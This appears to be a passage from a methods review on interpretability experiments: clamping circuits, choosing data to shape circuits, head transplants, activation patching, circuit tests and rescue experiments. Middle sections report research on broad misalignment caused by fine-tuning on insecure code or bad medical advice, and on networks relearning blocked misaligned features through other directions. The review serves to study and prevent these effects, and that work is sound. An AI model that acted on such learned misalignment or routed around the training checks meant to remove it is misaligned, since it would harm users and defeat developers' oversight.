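Tracing a head back through training can miss a part that once did the job and then stopped. Yao and colleagues saw some heads take over from others in this way in their study of verbs and subjects. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also searched the model at its low point, where they found heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name shifted the model's preference towards the right answer. The early model therefore worked differently from the finished one, with the copying already in place but not yet the suppression.

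### Holding part of a circuit fixed

Tracking shows the order of events, but not which events depend on others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested for these dependencies by clamping. At every training step, they set chosen activations to the values a working circuit would produce and let gradient descent train the rest of the network.

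In one experiment, a small two-layer transformer received two labeled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and had to predict the third image's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to get the answer from the sequence itself. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, while the network picked between the two labels at random, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

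A toy model explains the plateau. Singh and colleagues use vectors, but single numbers show the idea. Suppose a network has three parts with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and their product should be 1:

Loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient for a = −bc(1 − abc)

If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.1, the gradient for *a* is about −0.01. Improving one part barely helps while the others don't work, so all three improve slowly. If researchers clamp *b* and *c* at 1, the gradient for *a* becomes −0.9, and *a* improves at once.

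Singh and colleagues then clamped different steps of the real circuit, using a network with one active head in the second layer:

| What the researchers supplied | How the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step, which also copies that token forward | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 75,000 steps |
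| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Everything needed to find the matching image | Smooth improvement with no jump |

They conclude that the first-layer step, the search for a match, and the copying of the label have to develop together. Earlier accounts focused on the search and treated copying as easy.

Clamping also showed why the jump comes later on some datasets. Adding image classes slowed only the learning of the search, and adding possible labels slowed only the learning of copying. An ordinary training ablation would have shown the same late jump in both cases.

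Because clamping supplies a part, it measures how hard the rest is to learn, not whether the network needs that part. To test that need, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training. The network still learned the task whichever head they kept, though later than with all eight. These results come from one small network on an artificial task, and a language model has many more ways to compensate for a missing part.

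### Choosing data to change a circuit

Researchers usually change the data and then look for effects inside the model. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead start with the internal change they want and calculate which data should produce it.

For each attention head, they estimate how much its weights can vary without raising the loss, which they treat as a trace of the head's role. A table of numbers, χ, records how this slack responds when a given token in the training text counts for slightly more:

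Change in slack = χ × change in the weights on the data

Inverting the table gives the smallest change to the data that should have the desired effect:

Change in the weights on the data = χ⁺ × desired change in slack

In a language model with 3 million parameters, one pattern in χ linked the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated phrase. Wang and Murfet trained new models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four models per setting. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of two and four made them form earlier and match more strongly. Normal models typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of four often had three.

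The zero setting resembles HAPAX, except that measurements of a model, rather than a rule about the text, determined how most of the tokens were treated. It is useful that the intervention can strengthen the circuit as well as suppress it, because general damage to training could explain a missing circuit but not one that forms early. However, the pattern in χ also involves word endings, so changing the weights may have affected other mechanisms.

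Wang and Murfet also used data to choose between two algorithms. Their networks judged whether brackets were correctly nested, but the training examples also fitted a simpler rule that only compares the number of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers on sequences such as "))((", which never appeared in training. On a test of such sequences, 100 networks trained on the original data scored 31% on average. A network that checks nesting would score close to 100%, and one that only counts brackets would score close to 0%.

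The theory predicts that when two solutions have equal loss, training favours the one with more slack. Wang and Murfet therefore added examples that should reduce the slack of the nesting solution. All 100 new networks learned to count. A different set of examples, meant to reduce the slack of the counting solution, raised the average to 50%. But measurements showed that these examples had given both solutions more slack, especially nesting. They shifted training in the intended direction, but not in the way the calculation had predicted, so researchers still have to retrain to find out what a calculated change does.

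### Moving a mature part into an earlier model

Once researchers know that a part develops late, they can test whether it would work in a model that doesn't have it yet. Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point of the dip. They changed nothing else and did no further training.

| Model | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Share of the gap to the finished model | Accuracy after |
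|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35% | 69% |
| 410 million parameters | −0.70 | 1.88 | 68% | 89% |
| 1 billion parameters | −0.54 | 0.98 | 41% | 81% |

A positive difference means the model prefers the right name. One head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models, so the early models must already have contained the information that the head reads. The rest of the gap depends on other changes. Removing the head from the finished models also suggests this, since they still chose the right name 78% to 99% of the time.

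The transplant doesn't explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training text. Dahiya and Blondin write that distinguishing these explanations would require changing the training data or intervening during training.

Transplants work best between checkpoints of one run, because a head moved between models trained from different seeds may read from and write to the wrong directions. Researchers who plan to transplant parts between a baseline and a modified model should therefore start both from a shared checkpoint. Even then, a failed transplant is hard to interpret, because the head may be the right one but the receiving network unsuitable for it.

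### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raises a narrower question, which is whether a new behaviour depends on a particular internal feature. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning. If the feature is a direction *v* of length 1, they remove it from each activation *h* throughout fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Strengthening the feature at that point can no longer lower the loss, so the network has to fit the data in some other way. The researchers stop removing the feature before they test the model, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the model had never learned the behaviour or the removal was hiding it.

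Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that this method cut the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. They ran their own version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, removing the direction given by the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code at close to the control's rate. They ran each condition only once.

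Removing the direction at run time shows only whether a finished model uses it. Drake and Eberstadt also tried this, and it lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but in a model trained on bad medical advice. The two results therefore can't show which method reduces misalignment more.

*Learning from Negative Examples* compares the methods on the same four features, and only removal during training reduced the unwanted code to zero. This is weak support for that method. The study chose its features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and measured the original behaviour in another, Llama-3.2-3B. It also gives a rate of 16.7% for a model with no fine-tuning. If that figure applies here, a rate of zero means the extra training did more than stop the model from learning the behaviour. Holding four random features at zero would help show what else it did.

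Pushing a model away from a direction differs from removing the direction. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the misalignment direction while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, then tested it without the subtraction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three seeds, while subtracting random directions left it at or below its usual level.

They explain this as compensation by the network. Suppose the training data favour a value of 3 along the direction, and the researchers subtract 4. The network has to produce 7 to end up with 3, and once the subtraction stops, the full 7 remains. Drake and Eberstadt take the result as a warning against removing directions in general, but it applies more clearly to pushing, because removal leaves the network no offset to compensate for and Nadaf's version worked on harmful data.

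### When the network finds a way around

When some features are blocked during training, a network can also learn the same behaviour through others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised increases in a few features that controlled misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This cut misalignment by up to 95%, but misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

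Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed this kind of escape more closely in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained an image model on birds whose backgrounds always matched their class, so the model could classify each bird by the water or land behind it. Penalizing the use of one fixed "background" direction reduced the model's reliance on the background, but the model began to represent the background along a different direction. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps let the penalty track this change.

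Another method, LEACE, removes the information that a linear detector can use. After Fel and colleagues applied it to a middle layer, a newly trained linear detector scored 0.59 at recognising the background, where 0.5 is chance. But a nonlinear detector scored above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again two layers later, so the information was still in the network.

Before concluding that a behaviour doesn't need a feature, researchers should look for the feature again after training. They can retrain the linear detector, then try a nonlinear one, and then search other layers. If they find the feature, a further ablation can show whether the model uses it.

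### Finding what the finished model uses

The methods so far change how a model is trained. To find out which parts of a finished model matter, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes.

The replacement needs a control, as Dahiya and Blondin found when they patched the model's internal state at the second "John". Using the state from a prompt with a different name there raised the early model's logit difference by 0.95, but random numbers of the same overall size raised it by 0.92. The patch had therefore worked by destroying information, with almost no contribution from the new name. A narrower patch was more informative. It changed only which name the copying heads received from its first mention, and the heads' support moved to the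 new name.

According to *Position*, a 2026 paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues on causal claims in interpretability, patching can show that changing a component changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the component is *the* mechanism or that the result holds for other prompts. Alongside retraining, patching the baseline helps researchers choose what to target, and patching the retrained models helps them find what replaced it.

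A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually check that removing the circuit harms performance on the task, but Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that this is not enough and add two tests. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

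They used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. For each example, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that were kept for at least half of its examples.

| | Circuits of heads and MLP layers | Circuits of single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
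| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 1–5 points | 27–29 points |

The larger components are consistent but hardly specific to a task, while the neurons are specific but inconsistent. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks were MLP layers. Removing a layer that the model needs for almost everything will also harm its performance on the task being studied.

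The choice of method also affects which circuit is found. At the level of heads and layers, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one), while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

This affects any comparison of a baseline with a retrained model. Similar circuits may show only that both models have the same general-purpose layers, and differences may come from a change in the method used to find the circuits. Researchers should use the same method for both models and include the circuit for an unrelated task as a control.

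### A cross-test for networks

Applying the same post-hoc ablation to the baseline and the retrained model is the network equivalent of giving a knockdown reagent to mutants.

Finding the same ablation target in both networks is difficult. A rule such as "remove the five strongest induction heads" always removes five heads, even from a network with no real induction heads. It is better to define the ablation by what the mechanism does. For induction, researchers can block every head from attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This rule applies to any transformer, regardless of which heads perform induction.

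Suppose the retrained model never got a reward for copying but kept its ability on some task, and the results look like this:

| Model | No ablation | Induction attention blocked | Same amount of other attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Retrained | 88% | 85% | 85% |

Blocking induction lowers the baseline's score by 40 points and the retrained model's by 3, no more than the control does. The baseline therefore uses induction for this task, and the retrained model does it another way. The retrained model's small drop also shows that the block doesn't harm every network that can do the task.

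If the retrained model had fallen to 48%, the mechanism might have survived the change in training, or the block might damage something else that both models need. Measuring the retrained model's induction attention would help to distinguish these explanations. If there is almost none, the block had little to remove, and the researchers should look for a side effect.

The last column checks for the possibility that a retrained network withstands any cut better, since it may spread its work over more heads. If so, the control block would do less harm in that network than in the baseline. The genetic version has a similar problem, because compensation might protect mutants from a reagent's side effects.

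Researchers need to measure a feature's direction separately in each model. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a model's own misalignment direction halved its misalignment, but removing a direction found in a model trained on different harmful data did not reduce it.

### Rescue experiments

When an ability disappears after retraining, the simplest way to try to bring it back is to restore the missing element of the training procedure and train for longer. Researchers need to give another copy the same amount of extra training without the element, to check whether the ability would have appeared anyway. They should also train a new model normally for the same number of steps. If the rescued model regains the ability much faster than the new one learns it, most of what the ability needs was already in the model before the element was restored.

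If the ability doesn't return, the element may still have mattered. ResNet-50 recovered only slowly after its class-selective neurons were suppressed early in training, and a network might miss a sensitive period altogether.

Restoring the training element restores everything the model learned from it, not just the mechanism. A more precise rescue restores only the mechanism, by clamping its activations or transplanting its weights. In the BERT experiment, researchers could fix a few heads in the suppressed model so that they always link each word to its grammatical parent, then briefly train the weights that use those heads' outputs. They would do the same with a second copy, except that its fixed heads would link words that are similarly far apart but not grammatically related. If only the first copy recovered its grammar, links between grammatically related words would be enough to restore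 it.

The second copy is a control, like the faulty *egfl7* mRNA, which failed to rescue fish embryos when the normal version succeeded. Without it, any extra heads and training might seem to help.

Even a controlled rescue doesn't prove that the loss of the mechanism caused the loss of the ability. The misleading morpholino result for *pak4* had passed a rescue test. A working induction head could likewise restore copying in a network that had lost it for an unrelated reason. A rescue shows that the mechanism is enough to restore the ability in that network. The evidence that its loss was the cause is stronger if blocking the mechanism in the baseline also removes the ability.

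### A protocol for one study

The order below puts the steps that need the least compute first, because their results can change the more compute-intensive steps or make them unnecessary. The compute estimates assume ten seeds per condition and use one full training run as the unit.

| Step | What it allows researchers to infer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, the tests that bear on it and the smallest difference that matters | Nothing yet | None |
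| 2. Track the ability and the mechanism across the baseline's checkpoints | The order in which they appear | Running saved models |
| 3. Patch and ablate the finished baseline, with random controls | Whether this model uses the mechanism on these prompts | Running saved models |
| 4. Train one modified model and search it for the mechanism | Whether the change removed the mechanism, weakened it or moved it | 1 run |
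| 5. Train the baseline, the modified procedure and a matched control | Whether the change affects the ability by more than the control does | 30 runs |
| 6. If the ability survived, run the cross-test | Whether the retrained models still use the mechanism | Running saved models |
| 7. If the ability disappeared, try a rescue and its control | Whether the missing piece is enough to restore it | 2 runs |
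| 8. Block the mechanism itself throughout training, and block something unrelated in a control | Whether this procedure can produce the ability without it | 20 runs |
| 9. Repeat the main comparison in another model family or size | Whether the result holds elsewhere | 30 runs or more |

Step 7 takes as much compute as two full training runs if ten rescued models and ten controls each train for another 10% of the original length. A study that goes through step 8 therefore takes at most 53 runs, and one that stops before step 8 takes at most 33.

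Step 4 is the best place to stop and redesign. When Şahin and colleagues penalised induction heads directly, the model learned another way to copy. One pilot run is enough to reveal a failure like that before researchers commit to thirty. If the pilot shows that the mechanism has only weakened, they can strengthen the intervention or plan to report a partial removal.

Step 8 comes late because it needs a precise target, which the earlier steps help to define. Researchers who can already clamp or block the mechanism cleanly may prefer to do step 8 before step 5, since it tests the mechanism more directly than changing the data does. They should still check whether the mechanism appears in a new form in the resulting models.

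Even ten full runs may take too much compute for a large model. Researchers can instead start every run from a checkpoint saved 90% of the way through training, which reduces the compute for step 5 from thirty full runs to the equivalent of three. This tests only what is needed during the last tenth of training, and it leaves out any variation between seeds that arose earlier.
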